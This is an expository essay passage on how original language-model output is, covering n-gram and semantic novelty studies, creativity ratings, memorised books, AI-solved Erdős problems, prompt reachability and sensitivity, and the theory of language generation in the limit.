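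Part of the objection remains. In the regression experiment, a predictor with a lower training loss existed, but above the threshold the networks did not find it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* attributes this to a preference for simple solutions, but it is harder to explain why networks have that preference and what counts as simple for them. For language, nobody can yet predict which regularities a model will learn from a given corpus. It would have been difficult to predict from web text alone that GPT-4 would learn to decode a shift of 3 but fail at a shift of 2.

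## How much of what a model writes is new?

A model that has learned general regularities can write without copying, but it may still copy. Researchers measure how much it copies by comparing its output with its training text, and the result depends on what they count as new. Wording is new if the same run of words occurs nowhere in the training text. Meaning is new if no passage in the training text has the same content, even in different words. Readers can also judge whether a text is original and worth reading, but their judgement may not match either comparison, since a random string of words has new wording but isn't worth reading.

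### Counting new runs of words

The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its runs of n consecutive words that do not occur in the training corpus. Suppose the corpus consists of two sentences, "The tenant wrote to the council" and "The landlord complained to the newspaper", and a model writes "The landlord wrote to the newspaper". The 2-gram novelty of the model's sentence is 20%, because only "landlord wrote" is new among its five two-word runs, and its 4-gram novelty is 100%, because none of its three four-word runs occur in the corpus.

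| n | Runs in the sentence | New runs | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | None | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | "landlord wrote" | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | "the landlord wrote", "landlord wrote to" | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | All three | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | Both | 100% |

Only one pair of words is new, but that makes every longer run containing it new too. "Wrote to the newspaper" is also new, even though the corpus contains every shorter run in it. The share of runs that are new therefore rises with their length, n, so a percentage means little without the value of n.

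Long runs are nearly always new in human writing too, so a high percentage of new long runs does not by itself show that a model is original. Researchers therefore make the same count for human text and compare the two.

### The first counts, on small models

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, using a set of analyses called RAVEN. They studied three networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. They gave each model 1,000 openings from texts outside its training data and had it continue each one for about 1,000 words. They then compared the models' continuations with the original human ones.

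In the Wikipedia test, 2% to 3% of the models' word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For runs of three words, 17% to 22% of the models' were new, compared with 31% in the human text. Most runs of five or more words were new, as were nearly all runs of more than six, with a higher share in the models' text than in the human text. The models mostly used word pairs and triples from the corpus but joined them into sentences that it did not contain.

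The models did more than put different words into stored templates. McCoy and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to compare the structure of each sentence with those in the training text. About three quarters of the sentences from the Wikipedia models had a structure found in no training sentence, about the same share as in the human text.

GPT-2 made up words, such as "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified", because it can put tokens together in new ways. Of its new words, 96% were well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in human text. It was less reliable about what its new words meant. One text mentions a "1,240-lb" device and gives its weight as 735 kg, although 1,240 pounds are about 562 kg. When GPT-2 introduced a new acronym with its full form, the letters suited the full form in only 28% of cases, compared with 81% in human text.

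It is also easy to overestimate what is new, because only a search of the training data can establish that something is missing from it. McCoy and colleagues searched GPT-2's training data for mistakes like "becomed" and "teached" and found them for all 92 basic irregular verbs of English. Researchers who study how children learn language have often assumed that a child who makes such a mistake cannot have heard it from anyone.

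The models also copied a few very long passages. In several cases, GPT-2 continued an opening with more than 1,000 words, all copied from its training data. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repetition in the corpus causes this. The Wikipedia corpus contains 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and these articles share many sentences. All three Wikipedia models reproduced one 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in that corpus.

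### The same count on a larger corpus

In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the measurement on the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens. GPT-2's training data was 3% as large. Looking up every run of a text in such a corpus would normally take too long, so they built an index that finds the longest match just as fast in a large corpus as in a small one. They used it to test the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The results for the largest model are almost the reverse of the earlier ones.

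| | McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | Merrill and colleagues, Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 103 million words | 334 billion tokens |
| How they drew each word or token | From the 40 most probable | From the unaltered probabilities |
| Human text for comparison | From the same collection as the training text | Written after the training text |
| New pairs | Model 2–3%, human 6% | Model 8%, human 5% |
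| Longer runs | Above six words, the model's are more often new | Above four tokens, the model's are less often new |

For runs of ten tokens, 93% of Pythia's were new, compared with 98% in the human text. For runs of 100 tokens, the figures were 99% and 100%. In both studies most long runs are new, and the results differ only on whether the share is slightly higher or slightly lower for models than for people.

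Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference. Their results also point to two other reasons, one for short runs and one for long runs.

The sampling method affects how many short runs are new. An odd token makes an unusual pair with the token before it, and drawing only from the 40 most probable tokens rules out most odd ones. When Merrill and colleagues restricted sampling with top-k, top-p or a lower temperature, Pythia's short runs were new less often than those in human text, as in the earlier study.

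The choice of human text matters when comparing long runs. Merrill and colleagues first used documents that the makers of the Pile had set aside for testing, much as the earlier study had done. But 25% of these shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% matched it over their whole length, up to the first 1,000 tokens. Because the Pile contained duplicates, some of the supposedly unseen human text was also in the training text, which made Pythia's output look newer by comparison. When they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date, the human text looked newer than Pythia's. The formulaic articles in Wikipedia may have had a similar effect on the earlier comparison, but nobody seems to have repeated it with newer text.

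Within the Pythia family, model size still affected how much the output overlapped with the training text. At each token of an output, the index gives the length of the longest run ending there that also occurs in the Pile. This length averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest, and 4.7 for the human text. Larger models may overlap more because they can store more passages.

Temperature had a much stronger effect than size. The share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% with the unaltered probabilities to 71% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 69% when the system always took the most probable token. We would expect this if training makes the next token of a familiar run more probable. For runs of more than ten tokens, Pythia's loss on the last token was about half as large when the training data contained the whole run as when it contained only the part before the last token.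 A lower temperature makes familiar runs even more likely. Chat services often use a lower temperature, so 93% may be too high for their everyday output. But post-training also changes the probabilities, and Pythia has had none.

Many of the copied runs were text that people also copy. For example, Pythia reproduced 64 tokens of a standard software licence, a run that appears about 45,000 times in the Pile. Rewording a licence would be a mistake, so a measure that counts copying one as lost originality poorly reflects what a reader wants from the text.

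### When paraphrase counts as reuse

If a model replaces every third word of an article with a synonym, an exact search will find no long match, although a teacher would call the result plagiarism. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares passages by meaning. It uses an embedding model, a network that turns passages with similar content into similar vectors.

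Their program finds the 100 passages in the training corpus most similar to a generated text. It then cuts the text into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens and finds the closest match for each chunk among these passages. Human texts on common subjects also have close matches, so the program divides each similarity by the typical value for human text of the same kind and length. A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the corpus as new human writing is, and a higher score means it is closer.

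Davydov and colleagues tested two families of small open models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, whose training text is public. The models' output was closer to the corpus when they wrote without an opening than when they were given one to continue. This held for chunks of up to 500 tokens, a length at which exact matching finds almost nothing. They conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than counts of exact matches had shown.

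A specific opening made the output newer. After a 1,000-token opening from a text outside the corpus, SmolLM's continuations scored about 1, like human writing, and SmolLM2's were only slightly closer to the corpus. Without an opening, the most probable subjects are those the corpus covers most, and an unfamiliar opening shifts probability to less common ones. This supports the idea that new prompts can lead to new answers, although the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and nobody has repeated the test on large ones.

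Novelty also varied with the task. Davydov and colleagues tested models on school maths problems, rewriting and common misconceptions. They counted only outputs that passed a check for correctness or quality, because nonsense can also be new. Solutions to the maths problems were closest to the corpus, probably because there are few ways to set out a short calculation. Post-trained versions of the models scored as more novel than the base models.

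One of their examples shows how much such scores depend on the test for correctness. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of SmolLM2 answered that it is not harmful, which scored 4.88. The post-trained version warned of a blockage in the digestive system, which scored 0.51 and so counts as far more novel. Both answers passed the test, but its reference answer is that the gum simply passes through, so the more novel answer is also the more misleading one.

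Texts with similar vectors can also differ in meaning, because passages for and against the same proposal can share most of their vocabulary. The scores are more useful for comparing models or tasks than for deciding whether one particular text is a paraphrase.

### Do readers find new wording original?

Some researchers have used n-gram novelty as a measure of creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this measure in *Death of the Novel(ty)* by hiring 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely. In the main study, half of the passages came from stories in *The New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2, wrote the other half from summaries of those stories. The writers marked whether an expression made sense on its own, fitted its context, and was original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The study collected 8,618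 ratings, including those from a small follow-up with newer models.

The researchers measured how novel each expression's wording was by how improbable it was according to counts in the models' training corpora. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call the expression creative. But about 91% of the ratings for the quarter of expressions with the most novel wording were "not creative", partly because the writers rarely called any expression creative. They did so in only about 7% of all ratings.

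The measure also misses expressions that are creative but use ordinary words. About a quarter of all creative expressions had less novel wording than average. A writer praised one of them, a human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here", for what it revealed about a relationship. That effect depends on the story around the sentence, which an n-gram count doesn't take into account.

For the two open models, more novel wording was less likely to fit its context. With OLMo 2, each standard deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds of a good fit by almost 40%. The human text showed no such effect. People usually have a reason for choosing unusual words, while a sampling procedure can draw an improbable token by chance. Saakyan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, using five passages from each. GPT-5 described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", which was very novel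 wording, but a writer judged that it did not fit. The odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for these two models as for the human authors, though with so few passages the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

A later study, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), evaluated whole stories, 100 by people and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers rated them without knowing who had written them. The study also used automatic measures, including the Creativity Index, which is based on n-gram novelty. For a given length, say five words, the index takes the share of a story's words that are not part of any run of at least that length found in a very large web corpus. It then adds up these shares for all lengths from five to twelve words.

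The index had almost no correlation with the readers' ratings of creativity (0.07), and its correlation with each of the ten other qualities they rated was no higher than 0.11. Saakyan and colleagues found that the index did help predict whether experts would prefer a trained writer's imitation of a famous author or a model's, but it may just have picked up differences between human and machine prose.

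On a five-point scale, the readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. The models did better here than in the professional writers' judgment, but these human stories came from a Reddit forum where anyone can post, and most people who write there would not be published in *The New Yorker*.

Asking a language model to judge the stories did not solve the problem. The model Tutone and colleagues used gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, and its surprise scores for the human stories were almost unrelated to the readers' scores. They tested only one judge, an open model, so others may do better.

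The word "creative" covers several properties, including quality and novelty. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as relations between sets of texts. Quality is the extent to which a model's outputs fall within the set of valid answers, and novelty is the extent to which they go beyond the ordinary ones. Across 17 models and eight tasks, novelty often had a weak or even negative correlation with the other scores. Models can easily write something out of the ordinary, but making it worth reading as well is much harder.

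### Openings that lead to a single book

The averages so far describe typical output and don't show some extreme cases. After the opening of certain books, a model assigns nearly all of the probability to the actual text of the rest of the book.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it reproduced nearly the entire Harry Potter book.

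An opening can concentrate much of the probability on a single continuation. Given the beginning of a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model produced exactly the right next 50 tokens in about 35% of cases when it drew each token from the 40 most probable. That corresponds to a surprisal of 1.5 bits for the whole passage, while an ordinary passage of this length has 150 bits or more. The correct tokens must have had an average probability of about 98% each.

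These results are compatible with the low rates of copying in ordinary output. A model that has memorised a book is likely to reproduce it when a user types the opening. Without a prompt, the model will almost never write the book, because a story can begin in so many other ways that the model is unlikely to produce that opening itself.

It is only partly clear why models memorise some books and not others. Repetition is a likely reason, as with the rowing articles and the software licence, since famous novels circulate in many copies and people often quote them. Cooper and colleagues studied only models that continue text, so their results don't show how often a chat assistant would reproduce the same books.

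The differences between books also matter in court. A model that can reproduce one novel contains a copy of it in some form, but may contain hardly anything of another novel from the same corpus. Cooper and colleagues therefore find it too simple to call models giant copying machines, as some authors suing AI companies do, or to say that they contain only statistical correlations, as the companies argue. The differences also make it difficult for one lawsuit to represent all authors.

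### Solutions that nobody had written

Some outputs cannot be copies because no earlier text contained them. The clearest examples are solutions to open mathematical problems, since experts know what has already been proved and a program can check a new proof.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and 652 of those in an online catalogue were still unsolved in August 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, presents a test based on 68 of them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the catalogue, selected problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check every step.

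No solution to any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, the training data ended by June 2026 for every tested model whose developer has published the date. The models had no internet access during the test, but they could look up known methods in an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier.

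Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total of solved problems rose to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
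| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, of which at most about $5,400 went to the successful ones. The successful attempts also involved a lot of searching. In the official test, Astra worked on its two solutions for about 15 and 16 hours, during which it could run calculations, test parts of a proof in Lean and start again. The prompt stated what to look for, and the model found a valid proof by searching and checking among a large number of unsuccessful drafts, rather than drawing it as the first continuation after reading the problem.

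Every attempt succeeded on two of the problems, so those solutions were not luck. Astra made between two and five attempts at most of the problems it never solved. It may have had further successes that were not counted because the proofs had to be written in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the argument relied on.

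By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI links many of these solutions to OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Some of the solutions may enter the training data of new models, so a later model that solves one of the same problems may have copied the solution.

A model can't copy a complete solution to an open problem, but it can still build one from familiar parts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that human mathematicians often do the same, and that a small, overlooked change to a known method can solve a famous problem. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The unit distance conjecture was an exception, since many mathematicians had worked on it and published partial results.

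It is also hard to tell from announcements how often such attempts succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who has noted that only successes get announced. They mention one project that did publish its failures. Its system attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, about 2.5%. Judging whether a solution contains an important new idea is a separate task, and it can take experts a long time. Mathematicians had not yet assessed Astra's five solutions when Epoch AI published them.

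## How precisely can a prompt choose the output?

A text can be possible, reachable or findable for a language model, and each of these claims needs different evidence. A text is possible if the model gives it a probability above zero, reachable if at least one allowed prompt makes it the likely output, and findable if a person writing ordinary language can come up with such a prompt. People sometimes say that a model will write anything if the prompt is good enough, which mixes up the three claims. Every string that fits in the context window is possible, but it may not be reachable.

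Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taming AI Bots* that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps only with a small probability. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that count as equivalent. They also argue that, given enough time and memory, such a model can reach any meaning with near certainty. The argument is mathematical and depends on their assumptions about what a well-trained model is. It doesn't show how long the prompt would have to be or how to write it.

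### The reachable set

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) made the question measurable by borrowing the term "reachable set" from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft. They put a prompt in front of a fixed text and have the model always choose the most probable next token. The reachable set is all the outputs that at least one allowed prompt produces this way.

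In this small example with invented numbers, the fixed text is "The meeting is on", and the user may put one of two sentences in front of it or add nothing.

| Text in front | Friday | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| "Everyone is away on Friday." | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| "Monday is a holiday." | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The reachable set contains "Friday" and "Monday" but not "Tuesday", which is possible in all three cases but never the top choice. If the user could combine the two sentences, "Tuesday" would probably become reachable. The set therefore depends on which prompts the user may write, and a higher length limit can only enlarge it. A region, by contrast, contains the most probable continuations of a single prompt.

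Bhargava and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on short passages from Wikipedia. They used a program to search for prompts of up to ten tokens that made a chosen token the model's most likely next token.

| Target token | Model | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | All three | At least 97% |
| Each of the 75 tokens the model considered likeliest | All three | At least 85% |
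| Tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | Falcon 7B | 46% |

Some of the least likely tokens became the top choice with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the search reached, the unlikely ones didn't need noticeably longer prompts than the likely ones. A token's low probability without a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt can make it the top choice.

The percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are out of reach for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output too strongly in the wrong direction, no prompt below a certain length can cancel the effect.

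The experiment gives little evidence about which outputs a user could find a prompt for. The search could use any string of tokens, including ones that make no sense to a reader, and it aimed at one token at a time, while a user usually wants a paragraph.

### Too few short prompts for every paragraph

Short prompts can't reach every longer output, because there are fewer short prompts than longer outputs. If the system always takes the most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one output, so the number of reachable outputs can't exceed the number of prompts. The same limit applies to random sampling if "likely" means a probability above one half, because each prompt can make at most one output that probable.

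Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10^48 possible ten-token prompts. That is more than 10^43 prompts for each token in the vocabulary, which makes the high success rates less surprising. But there are about 10^241 strings of 50 tokens, and ten-token prompts can reach at most one in 10^192 of them.

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that nobody would ask for. But the limit is also severe for ordinary text if the prompt has to be ordinary too. At 1.3 bits per character and 4.79 characters per token, there are roughly 6 × 10^18 typical prompts of ten tokens, compared with 5 × 10^93 typical passages of 50 tokens, so almost all ordinary passages have no ordinary ten-token prompt that singles them out. There are as many typical prompts as typical passages only when the prompts are about as long as the passages.

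A prompt of that length can produce almost any passage by including the passage and asking the model to repeat it, but the user must already have the text. Similarly, identifying one book in Borges's Library takes a whole book's worth of information.

Short prompts can produce some passages, including memorised books that a model can write out from their first few words. The count allows for these exceptions but limits them to a tiny share of all passages.

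### Every output has an input vector

A theorem from August 2025 seems to contradict this. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that GPT-style transformers are almost always surjective, which means that every output has at least one input that produces it. "Almost always" means that any parameter settings for which this fails are so rare that training would practically never arrive at one.

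The reason is that each layer rescales its input to a limited size, computes a result from it, and adds that result to the original input. Because the rescaled input is limited in size, the result is too.

Suppose a layer takes in a single number and adds some amount between −3 and 3, and we want it to put out exactly 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. If the output changes without jumps, some input between 7 and 13 must give exactly 10. The same reasoning works for any target. Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, from topology, to extend it to vectors with any number of entries. In a stack of such layers, we can then work backwards from the last layer to the first.

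They also demonstrated the result on GPT-2, a model from 2019. With suitable input vectors, its final layer produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to prompts, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, because it assumes that the numbers in the input vectors can take any value. The network has one fixed input vector for each token, so a user of OLMo 2 1B can choose among only 100,278 points in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the input that the theorem shows to exist will almost certainly lie between them. The limit on the number of prompts doesn't apply to vectors that can take any value, because there are infinitely many of them. The theorem also concerns an output read off the final layer all at once, whereas a chat system feeds each new token back into the network. Even where a suitable input exists, there may be no practical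 way to compute it.

If the right input can make a model output a sentence it was never trained on, as in the GPT-2 example, then the output alone doesn't prove that the sentence was in the training data. Jiang and Haghtalab advise particular caution when the input is unlike those in normal use. This hardly weakens the findings about memorised novels, because the input there was the novel's own opening, in ordinary words.

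### Asking for a degree of formality

Most users want a text with certain properties, not one exact text. Many texts have those properties, so this should be much easier to achieve. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for stories with a stated formality between 0 (very informal) and 1 (very formal). A separate network scored each story. If the score was off, the next message included the requested and actual values and whether the story was too formal or too informal.

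They distinguished two meanings of "control", coverage and calibration, and measured them separately. A level of formality is covered if, from at least 90% of the conversation openings they tried, some request led to a story within about 0.1 of that level, even if the request was for a different level. Calibration is whether a request for 0.3 produces a story at 0.3.

Without examples in the prompt, none of the three small models covered the whole range within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal writing. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09. Feedback often made models overshoot, going from a story that was too formal to one that was too informal. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, a single turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them.

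Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could produce even the extreme values. The missing levels were therefore reachable, but not by plain requests with a number in them. The examples may have helped by showing how the scale works, since a formality of 0.3 has no set meaning in ordinary English.

In a separate comparison of Qwen models of different sizes, again without examples, larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Random output would miss by 0.33, and a model that always wrote at a formality of 0.5 would miss by 0.25. The request did affect the Qwen models' output, since the correlation between requested and actual formality rose with size before levelling off.

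These numbers apply only to this task and this way of asking. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when the task was to write an even or odd number or a text of a given short length. Formality is harder to measure than length, and a different scoring network might have given different errors.

Requests can also change properties that the user didn't mention. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when asked to make text harder to read, also made it more formal. On the evidence account, this is probably because difficult texts in the training data are usually formal, so a request for difficulty is also evidence for formality. Casual text that is hard to read is still possible, but the user has to ask for both properties, and the correlation makes that combination harder to get.

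### Different format, same request

If a prompt's meaning precisely determined the output, changing the prompt without changing its meaning would give the same result. Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested this on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They kept the instructions and examples the same and varied only the layout, such as whether a label reads "Passage:" or "PASSAGE", and what separates the label from the text.

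Accuracy differed by a median of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst of ten random prompt formats. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B changed by 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time.

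Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, varied only the character between the examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. This changed the accuracy of three open models on the MMLU exam questions by 18 to 29 points. Llama 3.1 70B was no less sensitive than the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with a question mark. The 33% was an outlier, more than four standard deviations below the model's average of 69%, so most characters made a much smaller difference. Telling the model which character separates the examples made the results more stable.

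But automatic scoring can mark a correct answer wrong. If a program expects the letter "B" and the model writes out the correct option in words, the program may count it as an error. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 wordings per task. With the usual automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this explanation. In its 140,000 outputs from four models, much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether a program could extract the answer.

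Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers to the 12 wordings were either all right or all wrong. That is reassuring about average scores, but for the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the wording. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always took the most probable token.

A stable average can hide such changes. If one wording gets questions 1 to 70 right and another gets 11 to 80 right, both score 70 out of 100, but their results differ on 20 questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found this pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example. Almost no wording was best or worst for all examples, so users can't solve the problem by learning one good formula.

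Rewording a prompt can still change the output of recent models, but the size of the effect depends on the task. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sorted 1,000 work tasks by whether AI could affect them. Each of three rewordings of the instructions left 84% to 89% of the labels unchanged. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or an object, and found no reliable difference in four models' answers.

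A prompt's wording can matter more when the task is open-ended. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far a model's inventions depart from the familiar. Across six wordings of the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Claude scored higher with four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra with the other two. The wordings did not mean exactly the same thing, and each new one had only ten answers per model, so some of the variation in scores may come from chance or from differences in meaning.

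Users would benefit from knowing beforehand which wording will work. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tested several automatic methods for predicting this for slightly different versions of the same question, and all performed poorly.

### Is a prompt a pointer?

In programming, a pointer is a number that gives the memory location of one stored item. One could think of a prompt in the same way, as the address of a text in the text space. The comparison fits the experiments with separators, in which changing one character could change the answer, much as one wrong digit in an address leads to a different item.

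In other respects, comparing a prompt to a pointer is misleading. A pointer leads to a single item, while a prompt leads to a region of continuations from which the system draws one. A program can keep the address of anything it stores, but there is no general way to work backwards from a text to an ordinary prompt that yields it. The item at the next address may be unrelated, whereas prompts with similar logits tend to have similar content, as the low-rank measurements showed. A prompt that almost works is therefore worth changing slightly instead of replacing.

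A prompt is more like a description. "A polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler" fits a vast number of letters, and the person who asks for one would be happy with many of them. But a description should still fit the same things when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and this is only roughly true of a prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) conjectures that questions with the same meaning may lead to different regions of the network's latent space.

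If rewording the prompt slightly changes the letter to the landlord, it hardly matters. A change matters more when a hard question has one correct answer, so it makes sense to ask that question in several ways and compare the replies. If the letter has to contain an exact sentence, the user should put that sentence in the prompt.

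## Can a model write new texts without writing invalid or false ones?

A model asked for a polite letter can write any suitable one, but it was trained only on examples of acceptable texts. Whether any method can reliably produce new, acceptable texts from such examples is a mathematical question. The answer is encouraging for texts that only have to follow certain rules, but less so for texts that also have to be true.

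### Generation in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this question as a game between an adversary and a generator. A language here is a set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences, and a string is valid if it belongs to the set. Both players know the same numbered list of candidate languages, each with infinitely many strings. The adversary secretly chooses one as the target and lists its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. After each example, the generator has to write a string that belongs to the target and has not appeared yet, and it gets no feedback on its answers. The generator succeeds, or "generates in the limit", if all its outputs from some step onwards are valid and new.

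Suppose the candidates are sets of numbers instead of strings, namely the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If the adversary starts with 12, 24 and 36, the target could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. All six sets contain 48, so 48 is a safe answer. If the adversary then lists 8, only the multiples of 1, 2 and 4 are left, and the generator can safely answer with any multiple of 4 that hasn't appeared yet, without knowing which of these sets is the target.

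Sometimes the examples don't guarantee that any new number is valid. Suppose a candidate can also contain a finite number of exceptions, such as the multiples of 5 together with 12, 24 and 36. If the first three examples are 12, 24 and 36, the generator can't rely on 48, because all three could be exceptions. It can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers so far and adding their difference to the larger one. This may produce invalid numbers at first. But because there are only finitely many exceptions, the two largest numbers will eventually both be regular members of the target (here, multiples of 5), and so will the result. From then on every output is valid, although the generator can't tell that it has reached this point.

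Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can succeed for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The obvious method, working through the list and moving on whenever an example rules out the current candidate, can get stuck. If the multiples of 2 come before the multiples of 4 on the list, and the target is the multiples of 4, no example rules out the multiples of 2, so the generator might keep writing invalid numbers like 6 and 10.

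Their method considers one more candidate at each step and discards any that lack one of the examples seen so far. From the rest, it selects each candidate that is a subset of every remaining candidate before it on the list. The selected candidates form a chain in which each set is contained in the one before, and the generator writes from the last set. If a candidate listed before the target doesn't contain the whole target, it is discarded once the adversary lists a string it lacks. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the target eventually joins the chain and stays there. From then on, the last set in the chain is the target or a subset of it.

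### Why identifying the language is harder

E. Mark Gold studied a similar game in 1967, in which a learner has to name the target instead of writing strings from it. A learner can do this for the multiples, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually stops changing. Gold proved that the task is impossible in general, even for some simple families of languages.

A simplified version of an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrates why. The candidates are the whole numbers from 0 up, those from −1 up, those from −2 up and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "from 0 up". The learner must do this at some point, because that set could be the target. The adversary then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "from −1 up", then adds −2, and so on forever. This process lists every whole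 number, so the target is the set of all of them, but the learner names a wrong set infinitely often. A generator can succeed with these candidates by always writing a number larger than any so far.

A system can therefore write acceptable texts without working out exactly which texts are acceptable. The theorem shows that this can be done even without negative examples or an exact definition of the language, though it doesn't show that language models work this way.

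### A generator that is always valid but very narrow

The game doesn't require variety. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, give the example of a generator that writes only new powers of ten. If the target is the positive integers, all its outputs are valid, but they include only nine of the numbers from 2 to one billion. A generator for English could write "this generator is very good", then add another "very" each time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own method can also become narrow, because it keeps moving to smaller sets.

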